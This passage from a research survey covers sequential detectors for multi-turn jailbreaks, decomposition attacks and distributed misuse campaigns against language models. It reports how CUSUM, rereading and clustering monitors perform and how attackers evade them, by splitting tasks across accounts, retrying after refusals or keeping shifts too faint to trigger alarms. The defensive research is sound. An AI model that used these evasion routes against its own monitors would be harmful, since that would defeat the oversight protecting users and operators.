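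SafeDream then converts the risk score r to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), subtracts a baseline κ and feeds the result into a CUSUM. The baseline is the average log-odds in benign conversations. If benign turns typically score 0.1, κ is about −2.2. A turn that scores 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85 and adds 1.35 to the sum. A filter that blocks turns above 0.5 would let that turn through, but three such turns add about 4 to the sum.

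Log-odds are a good choice because, if a well-calibrated classifier is trained on equal numbers of attacks and normal examples, Bayes' rule makes its log-odds equal to the log-likelihood ratio. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the token at which a model's answer starts to go wrong. It relies on a related result, that a network trained with cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error, can recover the ratio that CUSUM needs.

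SafeDream's risk score differs from that ratio because the network predicts whether an answer will be harmful, not whether the user is an attacker. Each score also reflects the whole conversation so far, so adding the scores counts early evidence repeatedly. Suppose a suspicious opening message makes an attack three times as likely, and the next two turns reveal nothing new. A detector that adds ln 3 at every turn will treat an attack as 27 times as likely after the third turn. Yan and colleagues cite the theorem that CUSUM is optimal, but it doesn't cover this use.

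When the sum is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream also uses a small model to simulate eight continuations with an attacker and eight with a benign user, each three turns long. If the sum rises much further in the simulated attacks, SafeDream raises the alarm at once.

Yan and colleagues tested the detector on three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks against one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The detector's lead is the number of turns between its alarm and the first answer that at least two of three classifiers labeled harmful.

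| Collection | Recall | False-positive rate (benign conversations) | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

The best of the eight rival methods had a lead of 0.31 to 0.55 turns. Five of the rivals were stateless classifiers, which on average raised the alarm only after the model had complied. Some of that lag was unavoidable because WildGuard, for example, had to judge the model's answers and so could not flag a harmful one until the model had complied.

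Whether SafeDream raises its alarm before or after the harm begins depends on how many classifiers must label an answer harmful for it to count. On XGuard-Train, the alarm comes an average of 1.53 turns late if one of the three classifiers is enough, and 1.54 turns early if all three must agree.

The false-positive rates would probably be higher on real traffic. GPT-4o wrote the benign conversations on the same topics as the attacks, which makes the test harder, but Yan and colleagues replaced any conversation that one of the three classifiers flagged. That removed the benign conversations most likely to cause false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, even a false-positive rate of 7.9% means that only about one in 90 flagged conversations is an attack.

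CPD Online and SafeDream share a weakness that is hard to see in short tests. Both subtract the signal's normal level before adding it to a running sum, so in ordinary use the sum has no tendency to rise or fall. A true log-likelihood ratio would drift downward, and the mean time between false alarms would grow exponentially with the threshold. Without that drift, it grows only with the square of the threshold, so doubling the threshold makes false alarms about four times rarer. That may be acceptable over five turns, but not over thousands of queries from one account.

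The remedy is to subtract a little more than the normal level. But F1 fell when Alshaalan and Rodrigues subtracted an extra 0.5 per token, and rose on all six models when they added 0.5 instead. Adding 0.5 raises the sum at every token, so longer prompts score higher whatever they contain. Attack prompts carry an extra suffix, so part of the gain in F1 may come from their length.

### Monitors that reread the conversation

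A detector can also use earlier turns without adding up scores. In the 2026 conference paper *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen Yueh-Han, Nitish Joshi and colleagues have a lightweight language model reread all the requests so far after each new one and estimate the probability that they serve a harmful goal. The monitor stops the conversation when the estimate crosses a threshold. Pratap and colleagues report that it had a 93% success rate on DecomposedHarm, a collection of decomposed tasks that Chen's team assembled.

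*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reran these monitors' prompts alongside its own on the DecomposedHarm tasks, with a Gemma 4 model writing the AI agent's side of each conversation. On all nine models that ran both versions, a monitor that reread the whole conversation had an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than one that saw only the agent's latest message. Even a model with 2 billion parameters reached 0.94 with rereading. Rereading takes more compute as a conversation grows, unlike updating a CUSUM.

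The monitors were good at recognising attacks but often flagged them at the wrong time. With Gemma 4 as the monitor and at most 10% of benign conversations flagged, the workable versions caught 78% to 96% of decomposition attacks. Their first flag fell within the benchmark's harm window in only 6% to 50% of attacks, even with thresholds chosen on the test data to maximise that share. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early.

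Many of those early alarms would be welcome in practice. The researchers examined 21 of them, and 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for a target's passwords. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, and only one had no basis. The benchmark counts an alarm during preparation as too early because the agent has not yet done any harm, but few companies would want to wait until it had.

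The researchers also made copies of the harmful conversations, changed so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. On nine of the ten models tested, monitors that judged the user's overall intent flagged 82% to 99% of these copies, and often treated the refusal itself as strong evidence of harm. The benchmark counts these flags as errors, but they are useful to a company looking for probing campaigns, because an attacker searching for a jailbreak produces a series of refusals.

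A false-positive rate of 10% is harder to justify. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type on Gemma 4 had no workable threshold, because too many benign conversations received the highest scores. An operator could use these monitors to select conversations for a second check, but not to close accounts without one.

### A CUSUM that missed the attacks

Pratap and colleagues added a CUSUM to the sequential-monitor design and got very different results. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations, 1,000 on each of six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacks split a harmful goal across the turns. The monitor scored each turn, converted the score to a log-likelihood ratio and added it to the CUSUM's running sum. They set the threshold on separate data to cap false alarms.

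| | Monitor raised an alarm | Monitor stayed silent | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 306 | 2,220 | 12.1% |
| Other conversations | 523 | 2,951 | 15.1% |

The alarms did not help find successful jailbreaks. Of the conversations that triggered an alarm, 37% were successful jailbreaks, compared with 42% of all conversations. Differences between the models don't explain this. If each model's alarms had been assigned at random among its conversations, they would have flagged about 361 successful jailbreaks instead of 306.

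Pratap and colleagues' explanation is that the score did not rise during the attacks. CUSUM's guarantee requires log-likelihood ratios that are negative on average in normal use and positive on average once an attack begins. In a decomposition attack, each turn may be a polite question that honest users ask just as often. Its log-likelihood ratio is then zero, and a sum of zeros never reaches the threshold. The guarantee doesn't apply to such a score. Pratap and colleagues infer from the alarm counts that the score did not rise, so their explanation is plausible but not directly demonstrated.

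All 6,000 conversations appear to have been attacks, and the "others" are those that failed, so the 523 alarms on them were probably not false alarms in the usual sense. The 15.1% figure therefore doesn't show how often the monitor would flag ordinary customers. Failed attacks may have set off more alarms than successful ones because a crudely worded attack is more likely both to trigger the monitor and to make the model refuse.

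Some of the 523 may be successes for the monitor, because an alarm is meant to end the conversation before it can become a jailbreak. But even if the monitor prevented a jailbreak in all 523, it would have flagged 829 of 3,049 attacks, or 27%, which is still poor.

The scoring was also weak. A keyword search scored half of the conversations and a language model scored the other half, and the published figures combine the two. A keyword search misses any attack that avoids the expected words, so the language model alone may have done better than 12.1%. Pratap and colleagues think the most important follow-up is to separate the results for the two scorers.

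The comparison with the reported 93% is also not fair. Yueh-Han and colleagues did not specify a CUSUM, and their monitor judges all the requests together, whereas Pratap and colleagues computed their sum from scores for single turns. Pratap and colleagues also think the separate requests in DecomposedHarm probably look more suspicious than those in their own attacks.

Four turns give any sequential detector little data. The detector in the worked run needs at least five flags, so it could never raise an alarm in such a conversation. A longer attack would make detection easier only if its later turns looked more suspicious than honest ones. The attackers used material already in circulation and did not try to avoid the monitor. A monitor that misses such attacks is unlikely to do better against attackers who try to evade it.

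### The score or the sum

Several of these papers changed one part of a detector at a time, which helps to show what matters most.

| Test | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CPD Online, LLaMA-2-7B | CUSUM instead of the highest single entropy | F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.82 |
| CPD Online, LLaMA-2-7B | CUSUM on the improbability of each token instead of entropy | F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.87 |
| SafeDream, XGuard-Train | No CUSUM | F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.88 |
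| SafeDream, XGuard-Train | No refusal directions | F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.74 |
| Misuse benchmark, decomposition attacks | Monitor sees the whole conversation, not just the agent's latest message | AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Misuse benchmark, prompt injection | Monitor judges the agent's latest action instead of the overall intent of the tasks | AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.985 |

The first two rows favour the sum. Alshaalan and Rodrigues conclude that accumulation, rather than the choice of signal, produced most of their improvement. But both of their signals come from the same token probabilities and tend to rise when an optimised suffix begins, so their experiment only shows how much CUSUM adds to a score that already responds to the attack.

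SafeDream's results suggest that the score matters more than CUSUM. Removing CUSUM barely changed F1, though it raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8% of benign conversations and made alarms earlier. Removing the refusal directions hurt performance far more. However, the thresholds seem to have changed along with the components, so these comparisons don't fully isolate each component's effect. For example, removing the simulated futures raised the false-positive rate, even though those simulations can only add alarms when the thresholds are fixed.

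SafeDream still depends heavily on earlier turns. When Yan and colleagues replaced the component that tracks the conversation with a network that handled each turn separately, the AUC for telling attacks from benign conversations on the same topics fell from 0.91 to 0.52. The history mainly affects the scores themselves, before CUSUM adds them up. The monitors of Yueh-Han and colleagues use history in the same way.

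The prompt-injection result is the clearest case. Changing the question put to the monitor improved its ranking from chance level to near-perfect, even though the underlying model and the conversation it could read stayed the same. When the question was about the tasks' overall intent, the planted instruction made a conversation look harmful even if the agent had ignored it, and no accumulation rule could have corrected that score.

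The choice of score therefore matters more than the choice of accumulation rule. CUSUM can turn a small average rise in the score into a reliable alarm, as it does for optimised suffixes, but only if the attack produces that rise. A company can check for it before deployment by taking recorded conversations and averaging what each turn would add to the sum, separately for attacks and ordinary use. If the average isn't positive for attacks and negative for ordinary use, the company needs a different score or baseline, and changing the threshold won't help.

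## Can a campaign spread over many accounts be seen?

A per-account detector will miss an attack if each account stops too soon, even if the score rises reliably during the attack. The detector from the worked run needs at least five flags on an account to raise an alarm. An attacker who sends 10,000 queries through 2,500 accounts, four from each, can never trigger an alarm, even though the classifier flags about 2,000 of the queries.

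The company could lower the threshold so that two flags among an account's four queries raise an alarm. That would catch about 450 of the 2,500 accounts. But if ten million honest accounts sent four queries each, about 5,900 of them would also raise an alarm. The 2,000 flags are strong evidence of an attack only if the company pools queries from different accounts and adds the flags together.

### Pooling the whole service

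The simplest way to pool is to ignore accounts and run one CUSUM on all traffic. The table gives first-order delays for the prober with a 20% flag rate, when false alarms are a billion queries apart and the detector is tuned to the campaign's share of traffic.

| Campaign's share of traffic | Overall flag rate | All queries before the alarm | Campaign's queries before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
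| 100% | 20% | 48 | 48 |
| 10% | 2.9% | 1,700 | 170 |
| 1% | 1.19% | 120,000 | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 1.019% | 11 million | 11,000 |

An attacker can send more queries before the alarm when the campaign is a smaller share of traffic. That number grows by a factor of about 3.5 when the share falls from 100% to 10%, and by a factor of about nine when it falls from 1% to 0.1%. On a service with a billion queries a day, a campaign that sends 10,000 in a day makes up only 0.001% of traffic, so it would be over long before an alarm. In the last row, the detector must also pick up a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 1.019%, and a news story or a software update could easily move the rate further than that.

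The company therefore has to ignore most of the honest traffic without knowing which accounts are honest. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) studies this problem for parallel data streams, where a change affects only some of them. Its method assumes that a small fraction of the streams has changed and is designed to suppress the noise from the rest.

Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, developed the idea further. For each stream, let Z be the number of standard deviations by which its recent total exceeds the normal level, or zero if it falls short. Chan's detector adds up

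g(Z) = ln[1 + p₀(0.83 e^(Z²/4) − 1)]

over all streams, where p₀ is about 0.01 for 10,000 streams. A stream at Z = 5 adds about 2,600 times as much as one at Z = 1, so thousands of slightly noisy honest accounts no longer drown out a few very suspicious ones.

Chan simulated 10,000 streams and raised the average of some of them by one standard deviation. Each observation from a changed stream carries 0.5 of evidence on average, close to the prober's D of 0.429. Every stream produces one observation per round, and false alarms are about 5,000 rounds apart. The table gives the average detection delay in rounds.

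| Changed streams | Single most suspicious stream | Plain sum of CUSUM scores | Chan's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7 | 246.5 | 37.7 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

If 100 of the 10,000 accounts belong to one campaign, the weighted sum raises an alarm after each of them has sent four or five queries. A detector that looks for the single most suspicious account needs about 14 queries from each. An attacker who abandons every account after ten queries would usually escape that detector but not the weighted sum.

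Knowing which accounts belong together would help far more than clever weighting. If the defender could add up the evidence from the right ten accounts, it would grow by 5 per round. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5, so the alarm would come after about two rounds instead of 13.

### Grouping requests by meaning

The 2026 monitor of Brown and colleagues tries to find the requests that belong together from their content. It handles each new request in five steps:

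1. A standard monitor, here the language model GPT-4.1-mini, reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each cluster, a group of related requests from any number of users. The request joins the nearest cluster and shifts its centre slightly, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
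4. The cluster stores the request and its score, leaving out duplicates, and the monitor adds up the cluster's *k* highest scores.
5. A language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious ones in the cluster, and allows or refuses it. This happens only if the sum has crossed a threshold and at least *k* stored requests are fairly suspicious, or if the new request looks bad on its own but not bad enough to refuse outright.

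The instructions for the last step tell the model that related evidence from several sessions counts for more than repetition within one.

Like CUSUM, the fourth step accumulates weak evidence, but harmless requests don't reduce the total. A busy cluster of harmless requests will therefore eventually include *k* that look fairly suspicious by chance, and this happens sooner when traffic is heavier. The language model in the fifth step then has to recognise that the cluster is harmless.

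The design is fast because the monitor compares each request with the cluster centres instead of every earlier request. About 99% of requests take hardly longer than they would with the standard monitor alone. The remaining 1% wait for the language model to read the cluster.

Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a weak model divides a hard computer-security exercise among separate GPT-5.2 sessions. The weak model solved none of ten exercises alone and 37% to 40% with GPT-5.2's help. They mixed 50 of these campaigns into ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. Recall is the share of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and false positives are again counted per benign conversation.

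| Benign conversations per harmful one | Cluster monitor | Standard monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% recall, 2.35–3.09% false positives | 75.0% recall, 2.72% false positives |
| 100 | 65.8% recall, 1.47% false positives | 55% recall, 1.47% false positives |

The cluster monitor is better in both rows, but its advantage at 100 times background is only five or six campaigns out of 50. At that ratio, a stream with 272 harmful conversations would contain 27,200 benign ones, and the monitor would refuse something in about 400 of those. Brown and colleagues say the advantage narrows as background traffic grows, and campaigns would usually make up much less than 1% of a real service's traffic.

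Refusing one request also doesn't stop a campaign, since the attacker may get the missing piece another way. The recall figures are best understood as the chance that the company notices something.

At a more sensitive setting, the cluster monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns at 100 times background, with refusals in 4.30% of benign conversations. To catch as many, the standard monitor had to refuse something in 9.01% of benign conversations. Brown and colleagues also report a time to detection of 25.4 harmful steps, down from 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Their measure, labelled TTD99, appears to describe the slowest 1% of campaigns, and it counts a missed campaign at its full length. Because the cluster monitor missed 15% of campaigns and the standard one missed 32%, the improvement may be a poor measure of how early the cluster monitor raises an alarm in the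 campaigns it catches.

### Two months of red-teaming

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, making over 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which no real attacker could, and could wipe the monitor's memory whenever they liked.

Two weaknesses led to design changes. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster contained enough evidence. The final version therefore matches each request to a set of nearby clusters. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and caused many false positives, so the monitor now removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious entries.

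In the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people looking for a jailbreak reuse variants of the same prompt under different user names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first and then levelled off. The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which the red-teamers tried to mislead the language model with fake approvals, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation.

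### The same buffer for one account

The idea of keeping only the most suspicious requests comes from Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of covert misuse, which uses biology questions. They assumed that the defender knows which queries come from the same user. A simple monitor that read each user's latest queries (fewer than 100) worked well when half of the user's queries were harmful, but failed when harmless queries pushed the harmful ones out of its memory.

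Their improved version kept up to 30 of the highest-scoring prompts from the user's whole history and gave them to a language model to assess together. With Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single prompts to 0.86 for classifying users. Llama Guard, a smaller model trained on the same kind of attack, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so most of the gain depended on using a model that could interpret 30 prompts at once. False positives still rose sharply when harmless queries far outnumbered harmful ones.

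The 2026 monitor keeps a similar buffer for each cluster instead of each account. It therefore doesn't need to know who sent each query, but it can fail in a new way because a cluster also collects queries from unrelated users. The 2025 paper points out that using several accounts has drawbacks for attackers too, since they need separate payment details and constant switching between accounts may look unusual.

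### Searches made of near-copies

Clustering works best when the attacker's requests resemble one another, as they do in an automated search for a jailbreak. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) builds a simplified version of the 2026 monitor and tests it on such searches. Once a cluster contains five different queries, a language model reads up to eight of them. If the model judges them harmful, the defence refuses every later query that falls in that cluster, whoever sends it.

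The experiments used 35 harmful requests, nearly all chosen because they were hard to jailbreak, and two search methods. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, from the AI Security Institute, needs only one bit of feedback per query. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal.

| | Classifier without memory | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, success rate | 77% | 0% |
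| PAIR, success rate | 80% | 9% |
| Benign queries blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

The first search never succeeded against the clustering defence, even with up to 250,000 queries per target. On ten easier requests, the language model flagged each attack's cluster within its first five queries. That is quick enough to stop a search before the attacker learns much. Few of the detectors described so far can do this for attacks on language models.

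But this defense refuses honest users ten times as often. On a service with a billion benign queries a day, a 3.5% refusal rate would mean 35 million refusals a day. Sabolić and colleagues removed borderline prompts from their benign traffic, so they expect the rate to be higher on a real service. If a cluster is permanently blocked, an honest user who asks about a nearby subject a week later is refused too. Raising the similarity needed to join a cluster reduces these mistakes but splits an attack over more clusters. Waiting for more queries before running the model on a cluster saves computation and hardly changes the false-positive rate.

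Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time.

### Large campaigns on one subject

Queries meant to copy a model are less alike than the steps of a jailbreak search, but there are many more of them. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether a company could notice such a campaign among real conversations if it couldn't link the accounts by payment or network data. Khilar took the real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and treated each internet address as one account. Khilar then replaced 50 accounts with campaign accounts that each sent as many queries as a typical user, about 1,640 a week in total.

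Monitors that tested each account separately caught at most 1% of these campaigns. The pooled monitors summarise the subjects each account asks about and compare the summary with the previous four weeks of traffic. They then search for a group of accounts that deviate from normal in the same way, and raise an alarm if the group stands out more than the most unusual groups of past weeks.

Khilar fixed the design, then ran it once on 17 weeks of held-out data. Three versions of the monitor detected campaigns of mathematics questions in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In the earlier development weeks, almost all the accounts that one version flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so a reviewer would get a reliable but incomplete list to start from. That version almost never detected campaigns that mixed many subjects.

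Honest users also act in groups, which Khilar calls benign coordination. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework problem, and a company may send one template from several accounts. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive of these groups. When Khilar simulated honest teams running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for copying. The monitor detects accounts that share an unusual subject, but a reviewer has to find out why.

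If an honest group sometimes behaves exactly as a campaign does, any test that flags the campaign will also flag the group. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks and the company tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks. Khilar proves that no test can then catch more than α/π of campaigns. For example, if a look-alike group appears in 5% of weeks and the limit on false alarms is 1%, a test can catch at most 20% of campaigns.

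If the behaviour differs even slightly from normal traffic, evidence can accumulate from week to week. The expected wait is again about ln(1/α)/D, now in weeks because D is measured per week. Long campaigns therefore favour the defender, provided normal traffic stays stable enough for them to measure the difference.

The test's main weakness is its scale. Campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of each sample, whereas a campaign of fifty accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. Khilar found no version that both kept false alarms rare and caught campaigns that made up 2.5% or less of the accounts. In one version, the campaign accounts still stood out as a group at every size, but the monitor could no longer find the right group among so many.

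### Pieces that don't resemble one another

Decomposition attacks are harder to pool because the pieces of a harmful task may have nothing obvious in common. An ordinary embedding would place a question about wiring far from one about chemicals. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder on about 8,700 harmful goals to place the pieces of each goal close together. A second encoder, left untrained, is there to avoid treating everyone who asks about a subject as one attacker. In the paper's own test on unseen goals, TwinGate detected over 76% of the harmful ones, with a false-positive rate below 0.2% of requests.

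TwinGate did much worse in a later paper with the same lead author. Sun and colleagues (the team with the 91 forbidden tasks) tested it with honest users who asked for the same functions as the attacker. They limited refusals to 1% of those matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. At settings chosen to meet both limits, TwinGate blocked nothing and every attack succeeded. At settings that met only the limit on matched requests, it refused 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

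The difference probably comes from the benign requests. In TwinGate's own test, the harmful goals came from safety benchmarks and the benign ones from general collections of instructions, so a detector could do well by recognising dangerous subjects. That doesn't work when honest users ask for the same code as attackers. The later test also cut off long requests before TwinGate could process them. Even after that fault was fixed, TwinGate's score separated the attackers' requests from the matched benign ones no better than chance (AUC 0.496).

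Sun and colleagues also tested a design modelled on the 2026 cluster monitor, and it stopped no attacks within the limits. Their version used a language model with only 2 billion parameters, which saw at most 400 characters of each request, so the result is weak evidence of how the design would perform with a stronger model that read more of each request.

### One actor or several strangers

Even a better language model could not always distinguish one attacker using several accounts from several unrelated users. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of code, and the three pieces together make a working attack tool. One person may control all three accounts and combine the answers on their own computer, or three programmers who have never met may each have needed one piece. The service sees the same words, accounts and times in both cases, so any rule based on them gives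 the same result.

Sun and colleagues prove this for every rule that uses only the visible traffic, however much memory or computation the rule uses. The proof also covers anything the service computes from that traffic, such as embeddings, classifier scores or draft answers. The missing information is what happens to the answers after they leave the service.

The proof relies heavily on the assumptions that the service cannot link the attacker's accounts and that honest people ask for the same pieces in the same way. Large campaigns often break the second assumption, as Khilar's results show, because thousands of queries on one subject form a pattern that few honest groups match. A task that needs only two to six pieces, like those in the test by Sun and colleagues, leaves hardly any pattern.

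The service can still stop an attack by refusing one of the pieces to everybody. Suppose honest users make 40 requests for the first piece of code, 25 for the second and 10 for the third. Always refusing the third piece costs ten honest requests. If the service flips a coin to decide whether to do so, it loses five on average and stops half of the attacks. Sun and colleagues prove that no rule can do better when the attacker tries each piece once and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests. With several protected tasks, the lowest possible success rate on the worst-protected one is

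max(0, 1 − B/C),

where B is the expected number of honest requests refused. To find C, take the number of honest requests for the least requested piece of each protected task, and add these up over all tasks.

The data contain 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same functions. To stop every attack, the service would have to refuse 17.5% of those honest requests. If it may refuse only 1%, attacks on the worst-protected task succeed at least 94% of the time. The average success rate over all tasks can be lower, because the service can concentrate its refusals on the tasks that need the fewest refusals to protect. Refusing 2.23% of honest requests stops the attacks on a quarter of the tasks.

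These percentages apply only to honest requests for the same functions, so the overall effect may be small. If one honest request in 1,000 is for such a function, refusing 17.5% of those affects fewer than two in 10,000 honest requests overall. A company might accept that for its most dangerous tasks, though the refusals would fall on a few people, such as security engineers. It would also have to know in advance which tasks to protect and which pieces they require.

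### When familiar users make a defence possible

The trade-off improves a great deal if honest demand comes from persistent groups that the service can recognise. If nearly all honest requests for a certain piece of network code come from a few security firms that have used the same accounts for months, a request from a new account stands out even when its wording is ordinary. The service can then refuse new accounts and keep answering the familiar ones, turning away few honest users.

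In the data of Sun and colleagues, this arrangement reduced the share of matched honest requests that must be refused to stop every attack from 17.5% to about 0.8%. If every honest job comes through a new account, however, account age doesn't help distinguish attacks from honest jobs, and the share returns to 17.5%. Between these extremes, they sampled random ways of grouping the honest requests and limited refusals to 1%. The median attack success was 80%, and most results lay between 36% and 91%. A company could find out where it falls between the extremes by measuring how many honest requests for sensitive functions come from established customers.

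Retries remove most of this advantage. An attacker who gets a refusal can ask again, and so can an honest newcomer. To stop somebody who makes R attempts, the service has to refuse all R of them, and it then refuses honest newcomers R times as well. Let β be the share of matched honest requests that the service may refuse, and d the share it would have to refuse to stop every single-attempt attack. For small β, the lowest possible success rate on the worst-protected task is roughly

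1 − β/(dR), or zero if that is negative.

With β at 1% and d at 0.8%, the service can stop every attacker who tries once. Attackers who may try twice succeed 37% of the time, and those who may try 16 times succeed 92% of the time.

Part of this deterioration comes from how the formula counts refusals. If the company instead counts the honest jobs it permanently refuses, R drops out and retries don't affect the trade-off. But the service must then keep refusing the same honest customers however often they ask, and its rule must not let an attacker find a version of the request that passes.

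The tested defences fell far short of that. Under favourable conditions, two simple detectors held attackers to average success rates of 9% and 0% on the first attempt, but one retry raised both to about 99%. An attacker can see from each decision whether a request got through, and the learning attacker described earlier needed only that. The defender cannot tell from a refusal whether it stopped an attacker or an honest programmer.

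### Evidence from outside the traffic

Sun and colleagues included a hypothetical defender who knew which accounts shared their answers. This defender stopped every attack without refusing any honest requests, so linkage, the ability to tell that different accounts belong to one actor, is very valuable. Real defenders can look for evidence of linkage in payment details, verified identity and an account's reputation. Some of these checks can use credentials that prove a customer is a distinct person without revealing who they are.

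For large campaigns, linking some of the accounts may be enough to find the rest. When Khilar gave a pooled monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts by looking for others that moved in the same direction. Khilar also gave the monitor the campaign's size and set its thresholds with knowledge of the test data, so a company should expect a lower detection rate. Still, an investigator who has linked a few accounts by a shared payment card could use those accounts' queries to look for the rest.

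Making new accounts expensive limits a campaign even when the company can't link the accounts. In the formula above, attackers can make R attempts through new accounts for free. If each attempt costs money, as with the account prices discussed earlier, the company can keep R small.

Khilar suggests an experiment in which the company slows down a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the timing is random, an attacker can't prepare for it, and changes in normal traffic can't bias the test. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams with backup accounts. A test with 12 weekly periods takes about three months. The test shows that accounts work together, but a person still has to judge whether they are doing anything wrong.

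The remaining option is to control how people can use the answers. If an AI agent runs its code only inside an isolated environment that the company operates, the company can see whether the pieces are combined and what they do. It could also restrict security tools to systems that the customer has permission to test. The proof by Sun and colleagues doesn't cover this kind of evidence because the evidence doesn't come from the requests. The company can collect it only where the work stays on its systems, and a user who receives code as text can run it anywhere.

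## What if the attacker knows about the detector?

The delay law assumes that the prober's behaviour doesn't depend on the detector. An attacker who knows the detector's rule and its γ can choose how far to depart from normal behaviour. A smaller departure delays the alarm but makes each query less useful to the attacker. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) works out the best an attacker can do under this trade-off. It calls an attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to γ, so that the alarm comes hardly sooner than a false alarm would.

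### Delay when the attack shrinks

In the simplest case, normal use produces a signal with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The attack raises the average by μ, which gives D = μ²/2. If the detector watches the signal continuously and uses the right μ, Khan's formulas for γ and the delay are exact, with D₀ also equal to μ²/2:

γ = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1) and delay = (2/μ²)(h − 1 + e^−h).

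Suppose first that μ is fixed. When γ is large, e^h dominates the first formula, so h is about ln(γμ²/2). The factor 2/μ² in the second formula doesn't change, so the delay grows only with ln γ, as in the classical theory.

Now suppose the attacker sets μ to 1/√γ. The factor 2/μ² becomes 2γ, and γ cancels out of the first formula, leaving e^h − h − 1 = 1/2. The threshold is 0.86 for any γ, and the delay is about 0.56γ. Making false alarms ten times rarer now makes the delay ten times longer. If μ shrinks faster than 1/√γ, the delay approaches γ, and the detector is no better than one that raises alarms at random.

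In their 2026 paper on separate observations, Ramtin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens when the attacker changes the spread of the signal instead of its average. It also happens with exponentially distributed data, a common model for waiting times.

### The square-root limit

Staying hidden has a price if a smaller shift does less damage. Suppose that the damage per observation is proportional to μ, and count one unit for each observation at a shift of one standard deviation. The total damage before the alarm is then μ times the delay. With γ at a million, the formulas give:

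| Shift μ | Average delay (observations) | Total damage (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.0033 | 233,000 | 770 |
| 0.001 | 564,000 | 564 |
| 0.0001 | 937,000 | 94 |

When γ is a million, damage peaks at about 770 units, or 0.77√γ. After n observations, the attack has moved the running total by nμ, while random variation moves it by about √n. The attack becomes detectable when nμ exceeds √n, after about 1/μ² observations. By then the damage is about 1/μ. A fainter attack therefore does more damage before it is detectable, until 1/μ² reaches γ and a false alarm is likely to end the attack anyway. At that point, μ is 1/√γ and the damage is of order √γ, or about 1,000 units.

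A similar law applies to hidden radio messages. According to *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020), a sender who knows a lower bound on the noise at the listener's end can transmit only on the order of √n bits in n uses of a channel without being detected.

So the detector limits a patient attacker but doesn't catch them soon enough to be useful. The most damaging attack in the table does 32 times as much damage as the boldest one but takes nearly 10,000 times as long. At one query a minute, its 233,000 queries would take more than five months.

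Because of the square root, making false alarms rarer can help a patient attacker much more than a bold one. If the defender raises γ from a million to a billion, the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows only from 24 observations to 38, but the most that a patient attacker can do grows from 770 units to about 24,000. The patient attacker would need 233 million observations to reach that maximum.

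The total damage an attacker can do depends on how fast the damage per observation falls as the attack becomes harder to detect. Ramtin and colleagues consider damage proportional to D^ρ per observation, with ρ between 0 and 1, and prove that the total is at most of order γ^(1−ρ). Damage proportional to μ corresponds to ρ = 1/2. If ρ is 1/4, even a very faint attack stays useful, and the limit rises to about 30,000 when γ is a million. If ρ is 3/4, the limit falls to about 30 for the same γ.

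### What the limit means for probing

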